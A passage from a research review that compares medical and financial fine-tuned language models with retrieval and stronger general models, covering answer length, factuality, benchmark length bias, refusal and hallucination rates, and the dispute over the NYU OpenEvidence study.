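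Fine-tuning on short examples leads models to give shorter answers, and long examples have the opposite effect. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), a small Llama model generally gave shorter answers after fine-tuning on general-knowledge questions with brief answers. *Ministral 3* (2026), which presents a family of general models, reports that adding long reasoning traces to the fine-tuning data improved scores in science and mathematics. However, the model also began to reflect excessively and backtrack, which its developers considered unnatural in a chat model.

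KMed's developers began its training for health conversations with 50,000 answers written by another model, Kimi K3. They had instructed Kimi K3 to point out missing information, state its assumptions and check the user's premises. All of these are useful in a medical assistant, but they make answers longer.

Rewards can lengthen answers too. At a later stage, KMed's developers had a judge model score answers against a list of criteria. When the judge scored each criterion separately, the answers became about twice as long as when it gave a single overall score. The developers suggest that an overall score stops rising once an answer is good enough, while separate scores keep rewarding every extra point. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) also reports longer answers from a model rewarded for structure.

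There's no reason to expect medical training to have one typical effect on answer length. Some medical models, such as BioMistral-7B, write hardly any reasoning.

### More claims, more errors

Suppose one model makes ten claims per answer and 90% of them are true, while another makes 25 claims and 92% are true. On average, the first model's answer contains one error and the second's contains two. The second model is more precise, but its reader is more likely to be misled. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is 65% for the short answer and 88% for the long one.

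The longer answer would need a precision of 96% to average only one error. A model that adds unrequested detail, as Porwal and colleagues' model did in almost 40% of its answers, therefore has more chances to be wrong even if its precision stays the same. Yet with K set to 19, the longer answer would score 0.96 on F1@K and the short answer only 0.62.

Precision also tends to fall as answers get longer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* tested this by asking GPT-4o for texts of 100 to 500 words. Precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5% for biographies, and from 98.1% to 96.9% for descriptions of other subjects, such as the Hendra virus.

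These seemingly small drops in precision matter more because longer answers also contain more claims. If claims increase in proportion to words, a 500-word biography contains nearly nine times as many errors as a 100-word one, compared with five times as many if precision had stayed the same.

The study tested three possible reasons for the fall in precision:

- **Early errors cause later ones.** The researchers made the first sentence of each biography false and let GPT-4o continue. The later sentences were about as accurate as before.
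- **The model loses accuracy as the text before it grows.** They asked for a section of fixed length about a person's career, after an earlier section of varying length. Precision in the career section stayed at around 92.5%.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. Covering two parts raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points.

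The evidence supported only the last explanation. If it also applies to medical models, training that lengthens answers without adding knowledge should make those answers less precise, while a model that had learned more medicine could write more before its precision fell. But the study tested only GPT-4o, and mostly on biographies.

Length doesn't explain every loss of factuality. The two SciLitLLM science models wrote 17% and 23% fewer words than their base models but still scored lower on factuality. The score penalizes very short answers, which may account for a little of the difference.

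### Med-PaLM's fuller answers

Google's Med-PaLM, an early medical model, shows the trade-off between leaving things out and getting things wrong. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues made it from Flan-PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters (*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, 2022). They left the model's own weights unchanged and used only 40 example answers, chosen and written with the help of clinicians, to train a short set of numbers that the model receives before each question.

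Clinicians then judged answers to 140 health questions from members of the public, without knowing whether a model or another clinician had written them.

| Clinicians' judgement | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important information missing | 47.2% | 15.1% | 11.1% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |

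Med-PaLM left out important information far less often, but slightly more of its answers contained errors. Singhal and colleagues suggest that both changes occurred because the training taught it to write much more detailed answers.

The evidence for more errors is weak, though. The increase of 2.6 percentage points is about four answers out of 140, which could easily be chance. Only one clinician judged each answer. The ratings also record only whether an answer contained any incorrect content, so an answer with three errors counts the same as an answer with one. Med-PaLM could have made many more errors than these figures suggest, or no more than Flan-PaLM.

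The fall in potential harm is much larger. Fuller answers may have contributed to it, but they can't account for all of it, because Med-PaLM's answers also agreed with the scientific consensus far more often (92.9% against 61.9%).

KMed-31B shows a similar pattern, but with a better result for accuracy. On HealthBench Hard, its completeness score rose from 21.4 to 45.8 and its accuracy score from 34.9 to 44.0, while its communication quality score fell from 73.0 to 69.8. But an answer can raise its accuracy score by including more of the correct statements that the test asks for, even if it also contains more false ones.

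Shorter answers needn't be less accurate. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that makes the end-of-answer token more likely once an answer has passed a set length. In a medical model with 1.7 billion parameters, the method cut average answer length by 72.8%, and accuracy on multiple-choice diagnosis rose from 40.8% to 44.0%. Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure whether the shorter explanations left out anything important.

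### Do health tests reward longer answers?

HealthBench scores each answer against a rubric, a list of points that doctors think a good answer should include and errors it should avoid. The more a model writes, the more of those points it is likely to cover. To offset this, HealthBench Professional has an adjusted score:

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

KMed's developers set c at 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard, with scores running from 0 to 1. On a 100-point scale, every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000 cost about 3 points on the first test and 8 on the second. The adjustment makes a big difference on HealthBench Hard:

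| Model | Score | Length-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (base model) | 23.0 | 18.5 |
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (general) | 38.6 | 41.2 |

On HealthBench Hard, penalizing long answers shrinks KMed's gain over its base model from 18.9 points to 6.8, and KMed drops from above GPT-5.6 Sol to far below it. On HealthBench Professional, which has a milder penalty, the gain falls less, from 12.3 points to 8.9. With that milder penalty, KMed's gain on HealthBench Hard would be about 14 points. Medical training improved the model's score under either penalty, but the size of the improvement depends on how heavily one penalizes long answers.

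In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of length more directly. They asked two general models for concise, ordinary or detailed answers to the same Chinese clinical cases. Scores rose by about 5.8 points out of 100 for every extra 1,000 characters. The detailed answers also had different content, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

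Zhao and colleagues also found that a medical model, Baichuan-M4, scored highest of ten systems on the open-ended cases without writing the longest answers. Five systems wrote more and four wrote less. It also scored highest after adjustment for length. Zhao and colleagues didn't test its base model, so it's unknown whether medical training changed the length of its answers.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) argues that graders with a rubric reward what an answer covers, not its length. One family of models wrote about 230 characters per answer and scored 0.875 on average, while another wrote about 520 and scored 0.868. Among answers to the same question, however, longer ones scored higher, with correlations between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74.

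That is a good defence of the graders, but factuality remains a problem because a rubric can only penalise the errors its writers thought of. A model may lose no points for a false remark about something the rubric doesn't mention, but it earns points for a correct remark that the rubric lists, so writing more usually raises its score.

### What long answers cost

KMed's answers on HealthBench Hard were about 1,500 characters longer than its base model's. That is roughly 250 English words, or about a minute of extra reading per answer.

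Long answers can also make important information easy to miss. A doctor taking over a patient's care may miss a drug allergy in the middle of a 3,751-word hospital summary, even if the summary is entirely accurate. A financial analyst could similarly overlook a warning about debt among several paragraphs of routine commentary.

For the operator, the main drawback of long answers is often delay, because a model produces its answer one token at a time. At 50 tokens per second, MedPsy-4B's average output would take 18 seconds, and its base model's would take 59. Longer answers could also reduce the number of people a hospital can serve at once when it runs a model on a single graphics card.

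Longer answers cost little with a model of this kind. KMed's developers assume a price of $0.25 per million tokens, averaged over input and output. At that price, 2,000 extra tokens would cost a twentieth of a cent. Larger models cost more, and the expense adds up over millions of answers.

Operators can change the answer length that training produced, most simply by asking for a shorter answer. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the median answer was three to four times longer with the detailed prompt than with the concise one. *ControlMed* (2025) describes a medical model trained with markers that let the user set the length of its reasoning, which reduced running costs with little loss of performance.

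### What a short answer can leave out

Shortening an answer may remove information a patient needs. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a system of several cooperating AI agents, reports that the system's answers of under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score on HealthBench Professional, at 0.47, because they left out points the rubric required. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and the average for those of 4,000 to 5,000 was only slightly higher, at 0.71. The developers chose a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters, with a limit of 4,000.

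In an example from Singhal and colleagues' Med-PaLM study, a clinician asked how to stop diarrhoea wrote a few sentences about fluids and food, and the evaluators considered the answer incomplete. Med-PaLM's answer, more than twice as long, added that anyone with severe or lasting diarrhoea should see a doctor, which is the kind of warning a short answer can easily omit. But it left out the clinician's warning against treating infectious diarrhoea with Imodium, a common over-the-counter remedy.

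## How specialised models compare with retrieval and with stronger general models

An organisation that wants fewer factual errors can fine-tune a model, give a general model the relevant documents with each question, or switch to a stronger general model. Fine-tuning is only worth the effort if it does better than the other two options or improves results when combined with them.

### Medical training compared with source documents

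*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) compared retrieval with medical training on one difficult task, writing the conclusion of a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones). The researchers collected 81 meta-analyses from PubMed and tested several models, including MedGemma 27B and its base model, Gemma 27B.

In the closed-book condition, a model received only the title of a meta-analysis. It broke the topic into smaller questions, answered them from memory and combined the answers into a conclusion. In another condition, it also received the abstracts of all the studies pooled in the meta-analysis, typically 11. In a more realistic condition, it had to search for those abstracts among 25,000, most of which were irrelevant. Three general models then compared each conclusion with the published one and scored it from 0 to 5.

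| Model | From memory | With the right abstracts | With a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B (general) | 1.77 | 2.58 | 2.37 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 2.17 | 2.72 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (general) | 2.90 | 3.16 | 3.03 |

When the models answered from memory, MedGemma scored 0.40 points higher than Gemma, a statistically significant lead (p = 0.004). When both were given the right abstracts, the lead shrank to 0.14 and was no longer significant (p = 0.054). The abstracts raised Gemma's score by 0.81, about twice as much as medical training did. Ha and colleagues conclude that good retrieval may be a better use of resources than fine-tuning.

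The conclusion about the size of the two effects is probably right, but the evidence that documents cancel out the benefit of medical training is weaker. The p-value of 0.054 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall in MedGemma's lead from 0.40 to 0.14 could also be partly due to chance. If the two leads were statistically independent, a fall that large would have a p-value of about 0.09.

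Nine people with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or biohealth also scored the conclusions for 20 of the meta-analyses. They gave MedGemma similar leads, 0.43 from memory and 0.15 with the abstracts, but neither was significant in such a small sample.

The results with search are more favourable to medical training. MedGemma led by 0.31 when each search returned five abstracts, as in the table, and by 0.15 when it returned ten. Medical training may therefore still help when some of the retrieved material is irrelevant, although the study didn't test either lead for significance.

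The choice of meta-analyses also favoured retrieval. Ha and colleagues kept a meta-analysis only if Gemini 2.5 Flash classified its conclusions as inferable from the abstracts. This made the task fair, but a hospital's documents may not contain the answer to a doctor's question.

In *FActBench*, Afzal, Vladika and Matthes (2025) had six general models answer 1,130 medical questions from biomedical experts, once from memory and once with PubMed passages that people had selected. Annotators with medical backgrounds rated the factual correctness of 20 answers of each kind. The average rating was 87.3 out of 100 with the passages and 62.7 without them.

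The evaluation method may explain part of that gap. The annotators checked answers against the source passages and Wikipedia, so a true statement that appeared in neither could count against a model answering from memory. Answers from memory also had no set length, which left more room for errors.

Automatic scoring against Wikipedia alone reversed the result, making answers appear less factual with retrieval. Afzal and colleagues report average FActScores of 38.4 with the retrieved passages and 71.3 without them, presumably because Wikipedia leaves out many of the research findings in the passages.

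### What retrieval doesn't fix

A model given wrong documents will usually produce a wrong answer. Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in every abstract and gave the models the altered abstracts instead of the real ones. All seven models wrote fluent, false conclusions and scored between 0.98 and 1.19, lower than any of them had scored with only a title. MedGemma did no better than Gemma, so medical training hadn't taught it to reject false evidence.

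This test was harsh because all the evidence was wrong, so any model that followed its documents would fail. In practice, a model is more likely to be given one outdated or retracted study among ten sound ones, and it might detect the conflict.

In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked 4,979 references from OpenEvidence, a retrieval-based assistant for clinicians, and confirmed none as fabricated. The science models that Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested, which had to produce references from memory, did much worse. But Lotan and colleagues didn't check whether the papers supported OpenEvidence's statements, and a system can cite a genuine paper that doesn't support its claim.

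Nor does retrieval ensure that a model uses a document properly, as Kim and colleagues found when they gave models full case reports.

### Small medical models and a newer general one

In the MedMeta test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher without any abstracts than MedGemma did with all the right ones. The test may have favoured Gemini, because Gemini helped select the meta-analyses and a larger Gemini model was one of the three judges. But other comparisons also suggest that a better general model can help more than medical training.

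*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 medical models with their base models on eight existing sets of multiple-choice questions. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Twelve of the 13 medical models scored higher on average than their base models, with gains of 17% for MedGemma 4B and 19% for BioMed-R1-8B.

Ren and colleagues' results are better for medical training than those of Jeong and colleagues, who tested older models and used a stricter standard. Jeong and colleagues counted small differences as ties, while Ren and colleagues report the raw gains. But Qwen3-8B, a newer general model with no medical fine-tuning, had the highest average. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which is half the size, also outscored all 13 medical models.

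Ren and colleagues then built a harder test, MR-Bench, from the records of 1,000 hospital admissions. The models received a patient's diagnoses and history and had to choose the missing medication or the right procedures from eight options. Many of the wrong medications could interact dangerously with the right one.

| Model | Eight existing tests | MR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (general) | 44.0% | 37.1% |
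| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (general) | 51.5% | 28.5% |
| BioMed-R1-8B (medical) | 61.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-8B (general) | 66.0% | 43.6% |

MedGemma 4B did much worse than its base model on MR-Bench despite its gains on the existing tests, while BioMed-R1-8B improved on its base by about 40%. Qwen3-8B again had the highest score among the small models, although the medical model MedS³-8B scored within half a point of it. GPT-5, a much larger general model, scored 64.1%.

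How much medical training helped depended heavily on the base model. HuatuoGPT-o1 has versions built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with the same training method. On MR-Bench, the training raised Llama's score by 31% and Qwen's by only 1.5%, but the Qwen version still scored higher. All nine medical models built on Llama outscored their base models on MR-Bench, compared with one of the three built on Qwen2.5. This fits Jeong and colleagues' argument that medical training adds little to a model that is already good at medicine.

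MR-Bench doesn't directly measure factuality, however. Its correct answer is what the hospital did, so a reasonable alternative counts as an error. The Llama base models may also have scored poorly because they struggled with questions that can have several correct options. If so, some of the gain from medical training had little to do with medicine.

*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports a similar pattern. MedGemma 27B often ranked second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. According to the paper, these results don't establish that medical fine-tuning is ineffective, because the models also differed in age, scale and overall ability.

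### General models and two clinical products

The best-known comparison in medicine is between general models and two commercial products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reported in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* that general models did better on exam questions and on HealthBench. They then repeated the study with newer models and added 100 real questions from clinicians. *Nature Medicine* published the new version in June 2026.

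The 100 questions were ones that clinicians at NYU Langone had asked the hospital's own GPT system. Twelve physicians judged the answers without knowing which system had produced them, with three physicians rating each one from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The physicians' ratings below come from the article's *Peer Review File*, and the other scores come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

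| System | MedQA (500 questions) | HealthBench (500 items) | Physicians' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The three general models scored higher than the two clinical products on every test, though Claude beat OpenEvidence on MedQA by only three questions out of 500. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical products. Google's AI search summaries got an average rating of 3.27, slightly higher than either clinical product.

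The higher-rated systems didn't clearly make fewer factual errors. The physicians also flagged answers that contained harmful content or hallucinations, and the systems didn't differ significantly on either. OpenEvidence got its lowest rating, 2.84, for clarity, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge".

The physicians' notes on low-rated answers support this reading. The researchers sorted the notes into types of error:

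| System | Factual error | Hallucination or unsupported claim | Incomplete | Disorganised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| OpenEvidence | 4 | 2 | 15 | 13 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

The notes were optional, so these counts are rough, but factual errors were rare for every system. OpenEvidence's answers were incomplete or hard to follow more often than the other systems' answers.

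The products' developers haven't disclosed which models they use or how they trained them, so the study can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. It doesn't compare retrieval with memory either, because both products retrieve medical literature and the general models had search tools too.

### The dispute over the study

One of the journal's reviewers objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench, that an OpenAI model had graded the answers in the original version, and that another OpenAI model had ranked first. The researchers replaced the grader with a panel of three models, but these were the same general models they were testing. They accepted that the physicians' ratings should be the main evidence.

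The reviewer also pointed out that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have seen the questions in training. The 100 clinical questions were private, which avoids this problem. Another objection was that the researchers typed questions into the clinical products' websites but queried the general models through programming interfaces. The researchers replied that the clinical products offered no such interface.

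The timing also differed, because the researchers collected at least some of the products' answers to the public tests in autumn 2025 and the general models' answers in February 2026.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. According to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, the company alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, responding for the team, said they stood by the results and had disclosed their interests as the journal required. UpToDate complained that the study's sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the study because the researchers had released only some of the clinical questions.

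Two outside experts Spichak interviewed found the clinical questions the most convincing part of the study. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, added that overall ratings favour general models because they write more fluently.

A rival study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite result. It used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. In their own specialties, 149 other physicians compared pairs of answers, again without knowing which system had written them. The accuracy score below is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost.

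| System | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

Physicians tended to judge longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. This may explain why it ranked last, but not why OpenEvidence led Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as OpenEvidence's. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among physicians who had no account with the company.

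None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, but the company sent the surveys and, according to Spichak, paid the physicians who completed them. Feng and colleagues credit the result to "targeted engineering and customization", which could include retrieval, prompts and layout as well as fine-tuning.

The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. The NYU clinicians had chosen to ask a GPT system, and the physicians in the rival study had chosen to ask OpenEvidence. People learn which questions a system answers well and ask it those, so each study may have favoured the kind of system its questions were originally put to. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also led on a set of HealthBench questions, though by a smaller margin of 14.1.

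Feng and colleagues' results also support the reviewer's concern about using models as judges. When GPT-5.5 judged the same pairs, it strongly favoured its own answers.

Both studies are already out of date. In September 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported that OpenEvidence had released three new models and that another, Darwin, had scored 100% on MedQA. This score is hard to interpret because, according to Ren and colleagues, MedQA contains wrong answer labels and questions about images that aren't supplied. A model is marked correct on a mislabelled question only if it gives the wrong answer, so unless OpenEvidence used a corrected version, some of Darwin's score may come from familiarity with the test.

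### Finding errors in financial documents

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find errors in financial documents such as research reports and contracts. They used GPT-4o to insert errors into 973 mostly Chinese documents, and financial experts checked the results. Some errors, such as the date 30 February, needed only general knowledge to spot. Others involved financial terms, such as a price-to-earnings ratio labelled as a price-to-book ratio. The hardest required reasoning, such as noticing that a report gave growth as 10.9% when its own table showed 5.7%.

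A model had to identify the faulty sentence and the type of error. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision and recall.

| Model | General knowledge | Financial knowledge | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 14.67 | 8.33 | 3.79 | 9.85 |
| Fin-R1 (finance) | 5.63 | 1.63 | 0.95 | 3.19 |
| DianJin-R1-7B (finance) | 18.72 | 17.19 | 8.66 | 15.81 |
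| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off (general) | 24.93 | 18.06 | 8.60 | 17.44 |
| Qwen3-8B (general) | 47.60 | 38.60 | 27.96 | 39.99 |
| GPT-4o (general) | 52.33 | 47.36 | 38.00 | 48.34 |

DianJin-R1-7B scored 6 points higher overall than its base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and almost 9 points higher on errors of financial knowledge, where financial training should help most. But Fin-R1, which He and colleagues compare with the same base model, scored 3.19, lower than that model. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of about the same size, scored more than twice as high as DianJin-R1-7B.

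Most of Qwen3-8B's lead came from its reasoning mode. With that mode off, it was only 1.6 points ahead of DianJin overall and about level with it on the two harder types of error. So for this task, the ability to reason over a long document mattered more than financial training.

GPT-4o's first place is less convincing because the model had written the errors and helped filter them. Even so, it scored well below the human reviewers' 63.63.

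He et al. conclude that training on related financial tasks doesn't improve error detection. DianJin's gain contradicts this, although neither finance model came close to the newer general models. The comparison also tests how well models find other people's errors, not how many the models make.

### General models also guess

A stronger general model can answer more questions correctly, but it won't necessarily abstain when it lacks the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those where it abstained.

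Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and rates for three other recent models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). The last column below shows what each rate would mean if a model knew the answers to 70 of 100 questions.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
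|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 15 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 1 |

All four are leading general models, but some guess far more often than others. A hospital or bank that switches to a stronger general model could therefore get more false statements if the new model guesses more often. These rates come from one test of factual knowledge, though, and could differ on a hospital's or bank's own questions.

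Guessing can also produce false alarms. In He and colleagues' test, GPT-4o found 57% of the reasoning errors, while human reviewers found 44%. But only 28% of the errors GPT-4o reported were real, compared with 85% for the humans, so a bank would have to pay someone to check all the model's reports.

A clinical product may refuse more often than a general model. In the NYU study, UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the clinicians' questions, while the three general models and OpenEvidence refused between 1% and 3%. The study didn't establish how many of those refusals were justified. Refusing is better than inventing a dose, but some users will go elsewhere if a product refuses a fifth of their questions.

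### When a specialised model still makes sense

A hospital or bank that must keep its data on its own machines can still run a small general model. In tests by Ren and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Thinking beat MedGemma 4B by 11 points on the existing question sets and by 16 on MR-Bench. At least for text, an organisation should try a recent general model before choosing an older medical one.

A hospital's private data may be a better reason to fine-tune. According to TechTarget, the NYU researchers suggest that hospitals build their own models from institutional data and use general models for less sensitive work. In their replies to reviewers, they cite research arguing that general models aren't clinical enough for hospital operations. That is plausible for tasks such as predicting how long a patient will stay, but their study didn't test a model built from a hospital's own data.

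Cost is another argument for small models. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, which presents MedGemma, reports that the most expensive model in its comparison had 500 times the computing cost of MedGemma 4B. MedGemma lost only a little general ability compared with Gemma 3. Larger models often did better, but MedGemma beat some much larger general models on medical images. The evidence on images is mixed, though, because the general model Qwen3-VL beat MedGemma at the same size in a separate comparison.

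A small model saves more money as its workload grows. The *Peer Review File* gives GPT-5.2's price in February 2026 as $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. A clinic that asks GPT-5.2 100 questions a day, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, would pay less than a dollar a day. A hospital group summarising a million notes, each with 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, would pay about $15,750. At the price KMed's developers assume for their 31-billion-parameter model, the same job would cost about $1,375. These estimates exclude the cost of fine-tuning and any hidden reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 uses.

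The case for fine-tuning is strongest when the task is narrow and stays the same. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B directly on financial error detection, its overall F1 improved by 10.70% over the base model, which was already fairly good at the task. CLEVER's results on clinical summaries suggest the same, but they don't include a comparison with the base model.

*GastroGPT* describes a customised model for gastroenterology that specialists rated at 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for Claude and 5.2 for GPT-4. The model did better on six of seven clinical tasks, the exception being follow-up planning. The test used only ten simulated cases, the general models are now very old, and the ratings measured clinical usefulness rather than factual errors.

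Some doctors already divide their questions between the two kinds of system. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for second opinions on difficult cases.
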